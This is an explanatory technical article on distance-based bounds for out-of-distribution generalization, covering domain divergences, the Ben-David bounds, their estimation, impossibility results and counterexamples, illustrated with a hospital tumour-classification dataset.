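# Out-of-distribution generalization bounds based on domain distance: their limits and the alternatives

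## What does it mean to bound a model's error on a new kind of data?

Out-of-distribution generalization is the ability of a machine learning model to keep working on data that differ systematically from its training data. A generalization bound is an upper limit on a model's error on data outside its training set. Classical bounds assume that these new data come from the same distribution as the training data. Distance-based bounds drop this assumption and limit the error on the new distribution to the sum of the error on the old one, a distance between the two distributions, and some remainder terms. It is less clear how informative such a bound is for a particular neural network, because the distance is the same whichever network training produces.

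### A tumour classifier and five hospitals

A medical example comes from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets for testing models under realistic changes in the data. One dataset is made from microscope slides of lymph nodes from five Dutch hospitals. The slides are cut into patches 96 pixels on a side, and the model must decide whether the central 32-by-32 region of each patch contains any breast cancer tissue. Its answers are checked against tumour outlines that pathologists drew by hand. Three of the hospitals supply the training data, which consists of 302,436 patches from 30 slides. Data from the fourth hospital is used for tuning and data from the fifth for the final test. The team chose the fifth for testing because its patches looked the most distinctive. Half of the patches in every split contain tumour, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

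Koh and colleagues trained DenseNet-121, a standard image-recognition network, ten times, changing only the random seed. Average accuracy was 93.2% on held-out patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. The first figure is probably slightly high, because those held-out patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches. When the team moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so the low accuracy there was not simply due to tissue that is harder to classify.

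*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports that the drop recurs in a new training run of the same network, with 96.6% accuracy on held-out patches from the training hospitals and 78.7% and 67.3% at the two others. Pathology now also has foundation models, large networks that developers pretrain on big image collections and reuse for many tasks. According to *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), all ten such models in its comparison strongly encode which medical centre an image came from, and classifiers built on them tend to confuse a cancer type with other types from the same centre. Kömen and colleagues later tested twenty models, and *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) gives their robustness scores as 0.463 to 0.877, with no model fully robust.

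### The vocabulary

A domain is a probability distribution over pairs (x, y), where x is an input, here a patch, and y is its correct label. The source domain S is the distribution the training data come from, here the three training hospitals combined. The target domain T is the different distribution on which someone wants to use the model, here the fifth hospital.

A loss function ℓ assigns a cost to each answer. For a yes-or-no task the usual choice is the 0–1 loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of a model f on the source domain is its expected loss there,

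R_S(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from S,

and the target risk R_T(f) is the same expectation over T. Nobody can compute a risk exactly, because that would take every patch the hospitals could ever produce. What one can compute is the empirical risk, the average loss on a sample. For the average network of Koh and colleagues, held-out samples put the source risk near 0.07 and the target risk near 0.30.

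The model class is the set of all functions the learner could output. For DenseNet-121, that means every possible setting of its millions of weights, including settings that no sensible training run would reach. A training algorithm takes a sample and returns one member of the class. Its parts include the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights), the initialization (the random starting weights) and the stopping time. Koh and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss on a small random batch, here 32 patches. They ran it for five passes over the data and kept the version that did best at the fourth hospital.

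A model is overparameterized when it has more parameters than it needs to fit its data. Many different weight settings fit the training patches equally well but can give different predictions on patches from elsewhere. The training algorithm determines which of these settings the clinic uses.

### When the images change and when the labels change

A domain's distribution is the product of two parts, P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x), where P(x) is how often each input occurs and P(y | x) is how inputs map to labels. Covariate shift means that P(x) differs between source and target while P(y | x) stays the same. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) lists differences in scanners, acquisition protocols and patient populations as common causes of covariate shift in hospitals. The paper calls a change in P(y | x) concept shift and ranks it as the most severe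 kind of shift.

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe how the labelling rule can change unintentionally. Centres in one international project may follow slightly different grading scales, or one may rely on senior radiologists and another on trainees. Suppose that only the fifth hospital's pathologists counted very small clusters of cells as tumour, and that this changed the label of one patch in ten there. A model that followed the other hospitals' rule perfectly would have a source risk of zero and a target risk of 0.1. Unlabelled patches from the fifth hospital would not reveal the problem. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy unless one can assume something about how the labelling changed, and they suggest recalibrating the labels or annotating part of the data again.

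Two other kinds of shift occur in medical work. In label shift, the disease is more common in one place than in another; Koh and colleagues removed this shift by balancing every split. In conditional shift, the same disease looks different from place to place. The hospital slides may not be a pure example of covariate shift. Earlier work had identified tissue staining as the main source of variation between them. A change in staining changes the input, but it can also change P(y | x). If a given shade of purple indicates tumour at one hospital and healthy tissue at another, the same pixels need different labels. Covariate shift is an assumption about a pair of domains, and the images alone cannot confirm it.

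### With and without a look at the target

*A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) defines domain adaptation as learning with plenty of labelled source data and little or no labelled target data. Usually, target inputs are available without labels. The hospital data could support this setting, because the original collection has 1,000 slides from the same five hospitals and only 50 of them have tumour outlines.

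Domain generalization is the harder setting, in which the learner has no data from the target. Koh and colleagues set up their main test this way, with target hospitals that are not among the training hospitals.

The difference matters for a distance-based bound because estimating the distance between two distributions takes samples from both. A hospital with unlabelled target patches could in principle compute the bound before using the model on patients. In domain generalization the bound still holds, but the distance in it is unknown until target data arrive, unless one assumes a limit on how far the new hospital can be from the old ones.

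### What a ceiling is worth

Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave the best-known version of the bound. In words:

target risk ≤ source risk + distance between the domains + remainder terms.

The HΔH-divergence is a distance between domains that depends on the model class and can be estimated without labels. Error bounds that use this distance also rely on the assumption that some model in the class does well in both domains.

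The bound's terms have to be estimated from finite samples, so the bound holds with a stated probability, written 1 − δ. If δ = 0.05 and we repeatedly drew new sets of patches from the same hospitals, the inequality would hold for at least 95% of the sets. In the standard theorems, it holds on those sets for every model in the class at once, so it covers whichever one training returns. The 95% is a share of the sets, not of patches or hospitals. The source and target are fixed in advance, so a sixth hospital would need its own distance.

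A bound can be correct and contain no information. The 0–1 loss never exceeds 1, so a ceiling of 1 or more holds for any model whatever, including one that gets every patch wrong. Such a bound is vacuous. Large model classes reach that point easily, even with no shift between the domains. Redko and colleagues state a classical theorem for a single domain: with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies

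risk ≤ empirical risk + √( (4/m) · (V ln(2em/V) + ln(4/δ)) ).

Here m is the number of training examples and V is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. With m = 302,436, as in the hospital data, and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.31 for V = 1,000 and 0.82 for V = 10,000. It passes 1 when V is a little above 16,000, and a network with millions of weights usually has a VC dimension far above that. On a balanced task the bound stops being useful sooner, because random guessing has a risk of 0.5 and the square root alone reaches 0.5 when V is about 3,000. These figures are also optimistic, because the theorem requires independent examples and patches cut from 30 slides are not independent. A distance-based bound adds the distance to a similar sampling term.

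Even a ceiling well below 1 can be useless for choosing between models. Suppose two networks both have an empirical risk of 0.07, and the distance and remainder terms add 0.38, so both get a ceiling of 0.45. If the first has a target risk of 0.10 and the second 0.40, the bound is true of both but gives no reason to prefer the first. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) makes the related complaint that bounds of this family "can prove too conservative to be useful" if the domains differ greatly in ways irrelevant to the task. For example, a colour cast can make two hospitals' images very easy to tell apart without affecting a given model's answers.

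The results for the tumour classifier were much like the two-network example. Data, architecture and settings were identical across the ten seeds, but accuracy at the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points. Accuracy at the training hospitals also varied, by 5.2 points, so the source-risk term would separate some of the runs, but that would not be enough. Koh and colleagues concluded that such runs include good models but that nobody can reliably pick them out using the training and validation data. The tumour task is an extreme case. Across their benchmark, excluding two datasets scored on small subgroups, the average standard deviation was 2.6 points out of distribution, only slightly more than the 2.0 points in distribution.

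### The claim about training

Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) state the objection more generally in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*. They write that the canonical bounds focus on measuring the distance between source and target but "fail to consider the optimization property of the learned model". They add that distances and complexity measures taken over a whole hypothesis class become loose for overparameterized networks, because their classes are so large. They propose bounds that account for the robustness of the trained model and the flatness of the minimum where training ended.

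The objection is a little too strong if read literally, because the source-risk term depends on the trained model and changes whenever training changes. Everything else on the right-hand side stays fixed. Bounds that depend on the learning algorithm also existed before 2024. The survey by Redko and colleagues has a section on such bounds for domain adaptation. Some use stability, which measures how much a model's loss changes when one training example is deleted. Others use robustness, as Morvant and colleagues did in 2012 and Mansour and Schain did in 2014. The objection is therefore best read as applying to the canonical, class-wide bounds.

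One can test whether a bound reflects the effect of training by comparing networks that reach the same empirical risk with different optimizers, initial weights or stopping times. The two domains, the training sample and the architecture stay fixed. If the networks' errors on the target differ but the bound is the same for all of them, the bound does not reflect the effect of training. To pass, a bound needs a term that changes with the optimizer, the initialization or the stopping time. This is only a minimum requirement, because a term could change with every seed and still be unrelated to error on the target.

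Researchers have already built bounds that change in this way for data without a distribution shift. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) analyses gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Its bound depends on the path the weights take during training and covers only the functions that gradient flow is likely to reach, a much smaller set than the full class. In the paper's experiments, the bound correlated well with the actual gap between training error and error on new data from the same distribution.

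## How does a distance between two domains become a bound on error?

The simplest distance-based bound uses total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two domains give to the same set of inputs:

TV(S, T) = sup_A |P_S(A) − P_T(A)|.

Here A ranges over all measurable sets of inputs, and sup (supremum) means the largest value, or the limit the values approach if there is no largest. Total variation is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same input.

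Suppose both domains follow the same labelling rule. A model f then makes its mistakes on a fixed set of inputs. Under the 0–1 loss, its source risk is the probability of that set under S, and its target risk is the probability of the same set under T. No set has a probability gap larger than the total variation, so

R_T(f) ≤ R_S(f) + TV(S, T).

If the two domains have different labelling rules, the bound also includes the probability that the rules give an input different labels, measured in whichever domain makes it smaller. Ben-David and colleagues proved this bound with twice the total variation. Feng and Tian (2024), in their teaching slides *Lecture 2*, bound the same step more carefully and need the total variation only once. For a loss other than 0–1 that never exceeds M, the distance is multiplied by M.

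This bound is often too large to be useful. If every patch from the fifth hospital had a colour cast that no other hospital's patches have, the set of patches with that cast would have probability 1 in the target and 0 in the source. Total variation would then be 1, and the bound would be vacuous even for a classifier that does not use colour.

Finite samples also cannot give an accurate estimate of total variation without assumptions about the distributions. For example, if there are a trillion possible images, both hospitals could draw at random from all of them, making total variation 0. Alternatively, the images could be split at random into two halves, with each hospital drawing only from its own half, making total variation 1. If we take 10,000 images from each hospital, the 20,000 images will almost certainly all be different in both scenarios, so the samples look alike and no statistical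 method can tell 0 from 1. Taking more images doesn't solve the problem, because the same argument applies with a larger set of possible images.

### Restricting the distance to a model class

One way out is to consider only sets of inputs that matter to the models in the class, written H. *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023) traces the theory of domain adaptation to Kifer and colleagues, who in 2004 used a restricted distance of this kind to detect changes in data streams. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006), then built an error bound on it. Their distance, the H-divergence, compares how often a single model g outputs 1 in each domain:

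d_H(S, T) = 2 sup_g |P_S(g(x) = 1) − P_T(g(x) = 1)|.

The proof of the bound, however, involves the set of inputs on which two models disagree, and usually no single model in the class picks out that set. Take two straight-line classifiers on a plane, one separating left from right and the other top from bottom. They disagree on two opposite quadrants, and no single line cuts those off from the rest. The 2010 version of the bound avoids the problem with the HΔH-divergence, which takes the supremum over pairs of models:

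d_HΔH(S, T) = 2 sup_{g, g′} |P_S(g(x) ≠ g′(x)) − P_T(g(x) ≠ g′(x))|.

It ranges from 0 to 2. Some authors, including Feng and Tian, leave out the factor of 2, so readers have to check the convention before comparing numbers between papers.

Half the HΔH-divergence never exceeds total variation, and can be far smaller, because disagreement sets are only some of the sets that total variation covers. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, source inputs always have an even third decimal digit, target inputs always have an odd one, and both are otherwise uniform. Then total variation is 1. Let the class consist of rules that label an input positive if it exceeds some threshold. Two such rules disagree on the interval between their thresholds, and any interval has nearly the same probability in both domains, so half the HΔH-divergence is only 0.002.

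### From the triangle inequality to the bound

The bound needs one more quantity. The joint error is the smallest sum of source and target risk that any single model in the class achieves:

λ = min_g [R_S(g) + R_T(g)].

Let f\* be a model that achieves it. If λ is large, no model in the class does well in both domains, and low source risk is poor evidence of low target risk. In the earlier example, only one hospital's pathologists count very small clusters as tumour, which changes one label in ten. If that hospital's images otherwise had the same distribution as the source images, the HΔH-divergence would be zero. But every model would be wrong about each relabelled patch in one domain or the other, so λ would be at least 0.1.

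Single-domain theory doesn't need to assume that the class contains a good model, because training error will be high if it doesn't. Ben-David and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that this check is missing when the source and target domains differ. A labelling rule can agree with some model in the class on source inputs and still be far from every model in the class on target inputs. Low source error therefore doesn't rule out a large λ, and measuring λ requires target labels.

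To derive the bound, write D_S(f, g) for the probability that models f and g disagree on an input from the source, and D_T(f, g) for the same probability in the target. Let f be the trained model. Whenever f gives a wrong label, either f\* gives a wrong label too or the two models disagree. This is the triangle inequality for the 0–1 loss, and it gives

R_T(f) ≤ R_T(f\*) + D_T(f, f\*).

Adding and subtracting the source disagreement changes nothing:

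R_T(f) ≤ R_T(f\*) + D_S(f, f\*) + [D_T(f, f\*) − D_S(f, f\*)].

The bracket is how much more often f and f\* disagree in the target than in the source. It cannot exceed the largest such gap for any pair of models in the class, which is half the HΔH-divergence:

R_T(f) ≤ R_T(f\*) + D_S(f, f\*) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T).

This step replaces the trained model with a supremum over all pairs of models, so the distance term is the same for every f in the class.

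When f and f\* disagree on a source input, at least one of them is wrong, so D_S(f, f\*) ≤ R_S(f) + R_S(f\*). Substituting this and collecting the two risks of f\* into λ gives

R_T(f) ≤ R_S(f) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ.

The replacement can make the bound much looser. Suppose the trained tumour classifier and f\* disagree on 4% of source patches and 10% of target patches, so the bracket is 0.06. Suppose the class also contains two networks that agree on every source patch but disagree on 94% of target patches, because one of them responds to the target hospital's colour cast. The distance term is then at least 0.94, even if no training run would end near either network.

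Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, explain that the supremum covers every pair of models because the true labelling function is unknown. This justifies searching over possible partners for f, since f\* depends on target labels, but not over f itself, which is known once training ends. Later work keeps f fixed.

### The sampling term

In practice one has samples, not distributions. Let d̂ be the HΔH-divergence measured on m′ unlabelled inputs from each domain. The 2010 theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in the class satisfies

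R_T(f) ≤ R_S(f) + ½ d̂ + 4 √( (2V ln(2m′) + ln(2/δ)) / m′ ) + λ.

V is again the VC dimension of the class. It matters because a rich class contains pairs of models whose disagreements separate two finite samples by chance, even when both samples come from the same distribution. V is multiplied by 2 because Ben-David and colleagues take the VC dimension of the set of disagreements between pairs to be at most twice that of the class. Replacing the source risk with the training error adds another term of the same kind as the one in the single-domain bound.

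The sampling term is large in their own experiment. They classified Amazon product reviews as positive or negative with linear models on 1,600 word and phrase counts, so V is 1,601. Each product type had 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews. With m′ = 5,000 and δ = 0.05, the sampling term is about 9.7, although the risk being bounded cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take roughly 98 million unlabelled reviews from each domain. They did not try to evaluate the bound numerically, saying they had far too little data, and instead used the theory to compare settings.

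More data shrinks the sampling term but not the distance or the joint error. Ben-David and colleagues applied this to a learner that also has some labelled target examples. They set V to 1,601 and the sum of the joint error, the divergence's sampling term and half the divergence to 0.715. With about 3,130 labelled target examples, minimizing their bound means ignoring the source data, however much of it there is.

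### Estimating the distance with a domain classifier

To estimate the distance, take equally many unlabelled inputs from the two domains, mark the source inputs 0 and the target inputs 1, and train a classifier g to predict the mark. Its error is the average of two shares: source inputs that it assigns to the target, and target inputs that it assigns to the source. It follows that 1 − 2 × error is exactly how much more often g outputs 1 on target inputs than on source inputs, which is the gap inside the H-divergence. The classifier with the lowest error has the largest gap, so

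d̂_H = 2 (1 − 2 × lowest error).

A domain classifier with 5% error gives a value of 2(1 − 2 × 0.05) = 1.8. If this value replaces the HΔH-divergence, the distance term is 0.9. With a source risk of 0.07, the bound reaches 0.97 before adding the joint error and the sampling term. A domain classifier with 25% error gives a distance term of 0.5, which equals the risk of random guessing on a balanced binary task. The term is zero only if the domain classifier does no better than chance.

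Values like 1.8 do occur. In 2006, Ben-David and colleagues studied a program that labels words with their part of speech, trained on the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on biomedical abstracts. They estimated the distance from half a million words per domain:

| Input representation | Estimated distance | Source training loss | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3 million original features | 1.796 | 0.003 | 25.3% |
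| Random projection to 200 dimensions | 0.223 | 0.254 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning, 200 dimensions | 0.211 | 0.07 | 21.6% |

Structural correspondence learning builds features from how words co-occur with "pivot" features that are frequent in both domains. On the original features, the distance is close to its maximum of 2, yet the tagger labels three quarters of the words correctly. The random projection makes the distance small mostly by discarding information, including information the tagger needs.

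The distance estimated with a domain classifier equals the HΔH-divergence only under conditions rarely met in practice. First, training would have to search over all disagreements between pairs of models in H. Training a linear domain classifier searches H instead, and the resulting H-divergence is at most as large as the HΔH-divergence (provided H contains a model with constant output). Second, training would have to find the classifier with the lowest possible error. For linear classifiers, even approximating that error is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known in general. Researchers therefore minimize a smoother loss, which can leave the error above its minimum and the estimated distance too low. Third, the samples would have to be large enough to make the sampling term small.

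Searching the wrong class of classifiers and training imperfectly both lower the estimate, but a valid upper bound on error needs a value at least as large as the true distance. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments have this problem. A high estimate is still informative. Apart from sampling error, an estimate of 1.8 means that the distance term is at least 0.9. A low estimate doesn't guarantee that the domains are close, because the domain classifier may be weak.

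One larger neural network can compute where two smaller ones disagree, so a large enough domain classifier can represent every function in HΔH. But nobody can certify that training found the best such classifier.

### Other distances

The main alternatives differ in what they take the supremum over and in which losses they allow.

| Distance | Supremum over | Losses covered | Estimable without assumptions on the distributions? |
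|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | all sets of inputs | any bounded loss | no |
| HΔH-divergence | disagreement sets of pairs of models | 0–1 loss | yes, if the VC dimension is finite |
| Discrepancy distance | pairs of models | symmetric losses that obey the triangle inequality | yes, for a bounded loss and a class of limited complexity |
| Integral probability metrics | a chosen set of functions | losses that lie in that set, up to scaling | depends on the set |
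| Kullback–Leibler, Jensen–Shannon | none over models | any bounded loss, by way of total variation | no |

Mansour and colleagues introduced the discrepancy distance to extend the theory beyond yes-or-no classification. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of models g and g′, between their expected loss relative to each other in the two domains:

disc(S, T) = max_{g, g′} |E_S[ℓ(g(x), g′(x))] − E_T[ℓ(g(x), g′(x))]|.

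With the 0–1 loss, this is half the HΔH-divergence. It also works for regression with absolute error. Squared error is harder to use because it violates the triangle inequality. The squared error between 0 and 2 is 4, but the squared errors between 0 and 1 and between 1 and 2 add up to only 2.

Their sampling term uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random noise on the sampled inputs. This can be tighter than a term based on the VC dimension, which does not depend on the data.

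Mansour and colleagues also rearranged the bound. Let f_S and f_T be the best models in the class for the source and for the target. Then

R_T(f) ≤ R_T(f_T) + D_S(f, f_S) + disc(S, T) + D_S(f_S, f_T),

where D_S now stands for the expected loss of one model relative to the other. Suppose there is no shift at all, the same model is best in both domains with a risk of 0.1, and training finds it. This bound gives 0.1, the correct value. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues gives 0.1 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.3, because λ counts the risk of the best model twice. Neither bound is better in every case. The rearranged one becomes large when the two best models disagree often on source inputs.

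The discrepancy can also guide training. Mansour and colleagues reweight the source examples to minimize the discrepancy between the weighted sample and the target sample. But reweighting cannot make up for missing data. If some disagreement set contains 30% of the target sample and no source examples, the discrepancy under the 0–1 loss is at least 0.3 whatever the weights.

One of their results does depend on how the model was trained. For kernel methods, which fit a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, they compare a model trained on source data with one trained on target data. The two models' losses at any point differ by at most a constant times √(disc/r), where r is the strength of the penalty on large weights, chosen by the user. The proof requires a convex loss, a target labelling function inside the class, and domains that agree on how to label the sampled source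 inputs. It does not apply to training all the weights of a deep network, because the loss is not convex in those weights.

Integral probability metrics put these distances in one family. Choose a set F of real-valued functions of the input and take

sup_{φ in F} |E_S[φ(x)] − E_T[φ(x)]|.

If the function class F consists of functions that are 1 on a set and 0 elsewhere, the distance is total variation when all sets are allowed, and half the HΔH-divergence when only disagreement sets are allowed. If F consists of functions whose slope never exceeds 1, it is the Wasserstein distance. When the two domains share a labelling rule and the model's loss, as a function of the input, belongs to F, the change in risk between them is at most this distance. Enlarging F covers more losses, but it never reduces the distance and usually makes it harder to estimate.

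The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead compares densities: KL(T‖S) = E_T[ln(p_T(x)/p_S(x))]. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence averages the KL divergences of each domain from their equal mixture. Both enter error bounds through total variation, which is at most √(KL/2) and at most √(2 JS).

Replacing total variation with √(KL/2) makes the bound looser. For two bell curves with variance 1 and means 2 apart, total variation is about 0.68 but √(KL/2) is 1, so the KL bound is vacuous. KL is infinite if the target produces inputs that the source never does. Ben-David and colleagues note the same about the related Rényi divergence, and contrast it with the HΔH-divergence, which becomes large only if the models also disagree on those inputs.

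### The same shape in 2026

Source risk, plus a distance, plus a term for disagreement about labels is still a standard form. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, a preprint, applies it to data that alternate between calm and crisis periods, such as share prices. Let π be the share of crisis data in training and p the probability that the next period is a crisis, given that the current one is calm. Then

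future risk ≤ training-mixture risk + |p − π| · (½ d_HΔH + λ),

where the divergence and the joint error compare calm with crisis data. If π = 0.1, p = 0.3, half the divergence is 0.9 and λ is 0.05, the added term is 0.19.

Poudel also gives an exact formula for the change in risk: (p − π) times the difference between the model's crisis risk and its calm risk. For a model with a crisis risk of 0.15 and a calm risk of 0.10, the true change is 0.01. The bound replaces this difference with a quantity that is the same for every model in the class. By the exact formula, a model that does equally well in both regimes has no change in risk, so a high penalty does not imply that all models in the class degrade together, as Poudel infers. The paper also estimates the divergence with a domain classifier trained in H, so the estimate has the weakness described above.

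The bound in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) adds two terms to the source risk. One measures changes in how common each class is, and the other is a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the features of each class in the two domains. The bound has no joint error term. It compares the domains class by class, so a change in the labelling rule shows up in the two added terms, but measuring them requires target labels.

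Yeom and colleagues make their bound optimizable by replacing the Wasserstein distances with a sum of three terms, including a training loss and the diameter of the feature space. No Wasserstein distance within that space can exceed its diameter, and the other two terms are never negative. The optimizable bound is therefore never tighter than one that assumes the largest possible shift in features.

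With an unbounded loss, the distance itself can grow without limit. Peng, Tadipatri and colleagues (2026), in *Recovery Guarantees for Continual Learning of Dependent Tasks*, show this for linear models with squared loss. The source inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance 1 in every direction, and the target inputs are the same except that the variance is s². Two models with weights θ and θ′ then have an expected squared difference of ‖θ − θ′‖² in the source and s²‖θ − θ′‖² in the target. For s > 1, the discrepancy is therefore

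disc(S, T) = (s² − 1) · (largest distance between two weight vectors)².

If the largest distance is 1, stretching the inputs tenfold gives a discrepancy of 99. Shifting the mean by a length a gives a discrepancy of a² if the weights range over a ball of diameter 1. Yet if the same linear rule generates the labels in both domains, a model that has learned the rule exactly predicts equally well in both.

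According to Peng and colleagues, several recent bounds for continual learning, where a model learns tasks one after another, grow linearly with a distance of this kind. Their own bounds depend only logarithmically on s. To get this logarithmic dependence, they assume that all tasks share one true predictor and that each task's inputs are a fixed transformation of earlier inputs. The bounds also require more stored examples per task than the model has parameters, which excludes overparameterized networks.

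## What can no such distance guarantee?

By the bound in the previous section, target risk is low when source risk, the distance and the joint error are all small. Measuring the joint error requires target labels, so many adaptation methods instead assume covariate shift, meaning that the source and target share a labelling rule. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that a shared labelling rule and a small distance are not enough to guarantee low target risk. The theorems apply to any learner that receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs.

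### Two problems that look identical

Suppose the distance is small but the joint error may be large. Between 0 and 1, the construction places the source inputs at the odd multiples of a tiny step and the target inputs at the even multiples. As in the earlier example with odd and even decimals, the HΔH-divergence for threshold classifiers is then close to 0. Every source input has the label 0, and the target inputs are either all labeled 0 or all labeled 1. Both cases satisfy covariate shift, because no input occurs in both domains and so none can have different labels in the two.

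The learner receives the same data in both cases. If its classifier outputs 1 on a share q of the target inputs, the target risk is q when the true labels are 0 and 1 − q when they are 1. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more, whatever samples the learner draws. For at least one of the two labellings, the target risk is therefore at least 0.5 with probability at least one half, however much data the learner has. The upper bound still holds, because the joint error is 0 when the target labels are 0 and close to 1 when they are 1. But the learner cannot determine which case it is in without target labels.

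Covariate shift with a small joint error isn't enough either. Here the classifiers output 1 below a threshold and 0 above it, and the domains look like this:

| Range of inputs | Share of source | Source label | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.85 | 85% | 1 | 0% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.95 to 1 | 5% | 1 | 100% |

In the top range, source and target inputs alternate as before, so the target labels can again be all 0 or all 1. A threshold at 0.85 labels every target input 0 and has a source risk of 0.05, while a threshold at 1 labels them all 1 and has a source risk of 0.10. So the joint error is at most 0.10 in both cases, but half the HΔH-divergence is 0.95. The learner still can't distinguish the two cases, and its target risks in them still add up to 1.

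Reweighting, the method of Mansour and colleagues that weights source examples to resemble the target sample, can also fail on this layout. It puts nearly all the weight on the top range, where the source labels are 1, and so chooses the threshold at 1, whereas plain training on the source chooses 0.85. This cuts the target risk from 1 to 0 if the target labels are 1, but raises it from 0 to 1 if they are 0.

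The theorems show that a guarantee needs both a small distance and a small joint error. Covariate shift can't replace either condition, and it adds nothing when both hold. This is a worst-case result. Every learner fails on some problem, but that doesn't mean every problem with covariate shift is unsolvable. The constructions are also artificial, since the two domains share no inputs and labels can flip between neighbouring points. Ben-David and colleagues address the lack of shared inputs by giving the missing inputs a very small probability, so that samples of a given size will rarely contain them.

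In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner show that the total number of examples a learner needs grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under the stronger assumptions that the domains are closely related and that a small class contains a perfect classifier for the target. A shared labelling rule transfers a label directly only when the same input appears in both samples, which almost never happens with a trillion possible images. They also show that, in some settings, most of the examples can be unlabelled target inputs, and the labelled source sample need only be the usual size for the VC dimension.

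### Making the domains indistinguishable

Many methods are designed to reduce the distance by changing how the network represents its inputs. The network maps each input x to features g(x), and a classifier h predicts the label from the features. Domain-adversarial training, which Ganin and colleagues proposed in 2016, trains g so that a second classifier cannot distinguish source features from target features, while h keeps the source error low. This reduces the first two terms of the bound, the source error and the distance, but the joint error remains unobserved.

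Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example of a representation in which the source error and the distance between domains are both zero, but every target prediction is wrong. Source inputs are uniform on (−1, 0), with label 1 above −1/2. Target inputs are uniform on (1, 2), with label 1 below 3/2. A classifier on the original inputs that outputs 1 only between −1/2 and 3/2 makes no mistakes in either domain.

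Now let g move source inputs up by 1 and target inputs down by 1. The features are uniform on (0, 1) in both domains, so any distance between them is zero. But label 1 now belongs to the upper half of the features in the source and to the lower half in the target. Whatever h predicts at a given feature value is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so

R_S(h∘g) + R_T(h∘g) = 1,

where h∘g means applying g and then h. A source risk of 0 forces a target risk of 1. The joint error was 0 on the original inputs and is 1 on the features.

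A small change to g fixes this. If g instead sends each target input x to 2 − x, the target features are still uniform on (0, 1), but label 1 now belongs to the upper half in both domains, so the same h has zero risk in both. The two versions of g have the same source error and distance, so minimizing the training objective doesn't favor the version that works on the target.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound that applies whenever the domains contain different shares of each label:

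R_S(h∘g) + R_T(h∘g) ≥ ½ (d_JS(labels) − d_JS(features))².

Here d_JS is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between source and target, computed with base-2 logarithms so that it lies between 0 and 1. The inequality requires the label distance to be at least as large as the feature distance. To prove it, note that applying h cannot increase a distance, so the predicted labels in the two domains are no further apart than the features. Within each domain, the distance between predicted and true labels is at most the square root of the risk. The triangle inequality then gives

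d_JS(labels) ≤ d_JS(features) + √R_S + √R_T,

and squaring gives the result.

Suppose half of the source patches contain tumour but only 10% of the target patches do. With perfectly aligned features, the lower bound is about 0.07, but a direct count raises it to 0.4. Because the features have the same distribution in both domains, h must predict tumour on the same share q of patches in each. Its source risk is then at least |0.5 − q| and its target risk at least |0.1 − q|, which sum to at least 0.4. A model with no source errors would therefore misclassify at least 40% of target patches, while labelling every target patch healthy would misclassify only 10%.

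Training that aligns the features completely is therefore harmful when the disease is more common in one hospital than in another. Zhao and colleagues recommend considering the label distributions as well as the features. The lower bound still holds when each domain has its own feature map. Alignment can also fail when the label shares are equal. In their counterexample, half of each domain has label 1, so the lower bound is 0, but the actual risks add up to 1.

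They also ran domain-adversarial training on four source–target pairs drawn from three collections of digit images. Target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations, then slowly fell while training accuracy on the source kept rising. This decline is consistent with the lower bound, because digit frequencies differ across the three collections. But a mismatch like the one in the counterexample could produce the same decline, so the accuracy curves alone don't establish the cause.

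### Transfer can be easier in one direction

A large distance doesn't rule out good transfer. Let the source be uniform on [0, 1] and the target uniform on [0, 0.1], with the same threshold rule labelling both. Two threshold classifiers disagree on an interval. The interval [0, 0.1] has probability 1 in the target and 0.1 in the source, so half the HΔH-divergence is 0.9. But the target density is never more than ten times the source density. Any set of mistakes is therefore at most ten times as probable in the target, and

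R_T(f) ≤ 10 R_S(f).

A source risk of 0.01 guarantees a target risk of at most 0.10. The distance-based bound gives 0.91.

If the domains are swapped, so that training covers only [0, 0.1], the distance is still 0.9. If the true threshold is at 0.1, all training inputs have the same label, and a classifier that gives this label to everything has a source risk of 0 and a target risk of 0.9, exactly the value of the distance-based bound. Because the distance is symmetric, a value large enough for the harder direction is far too large for the easier one.

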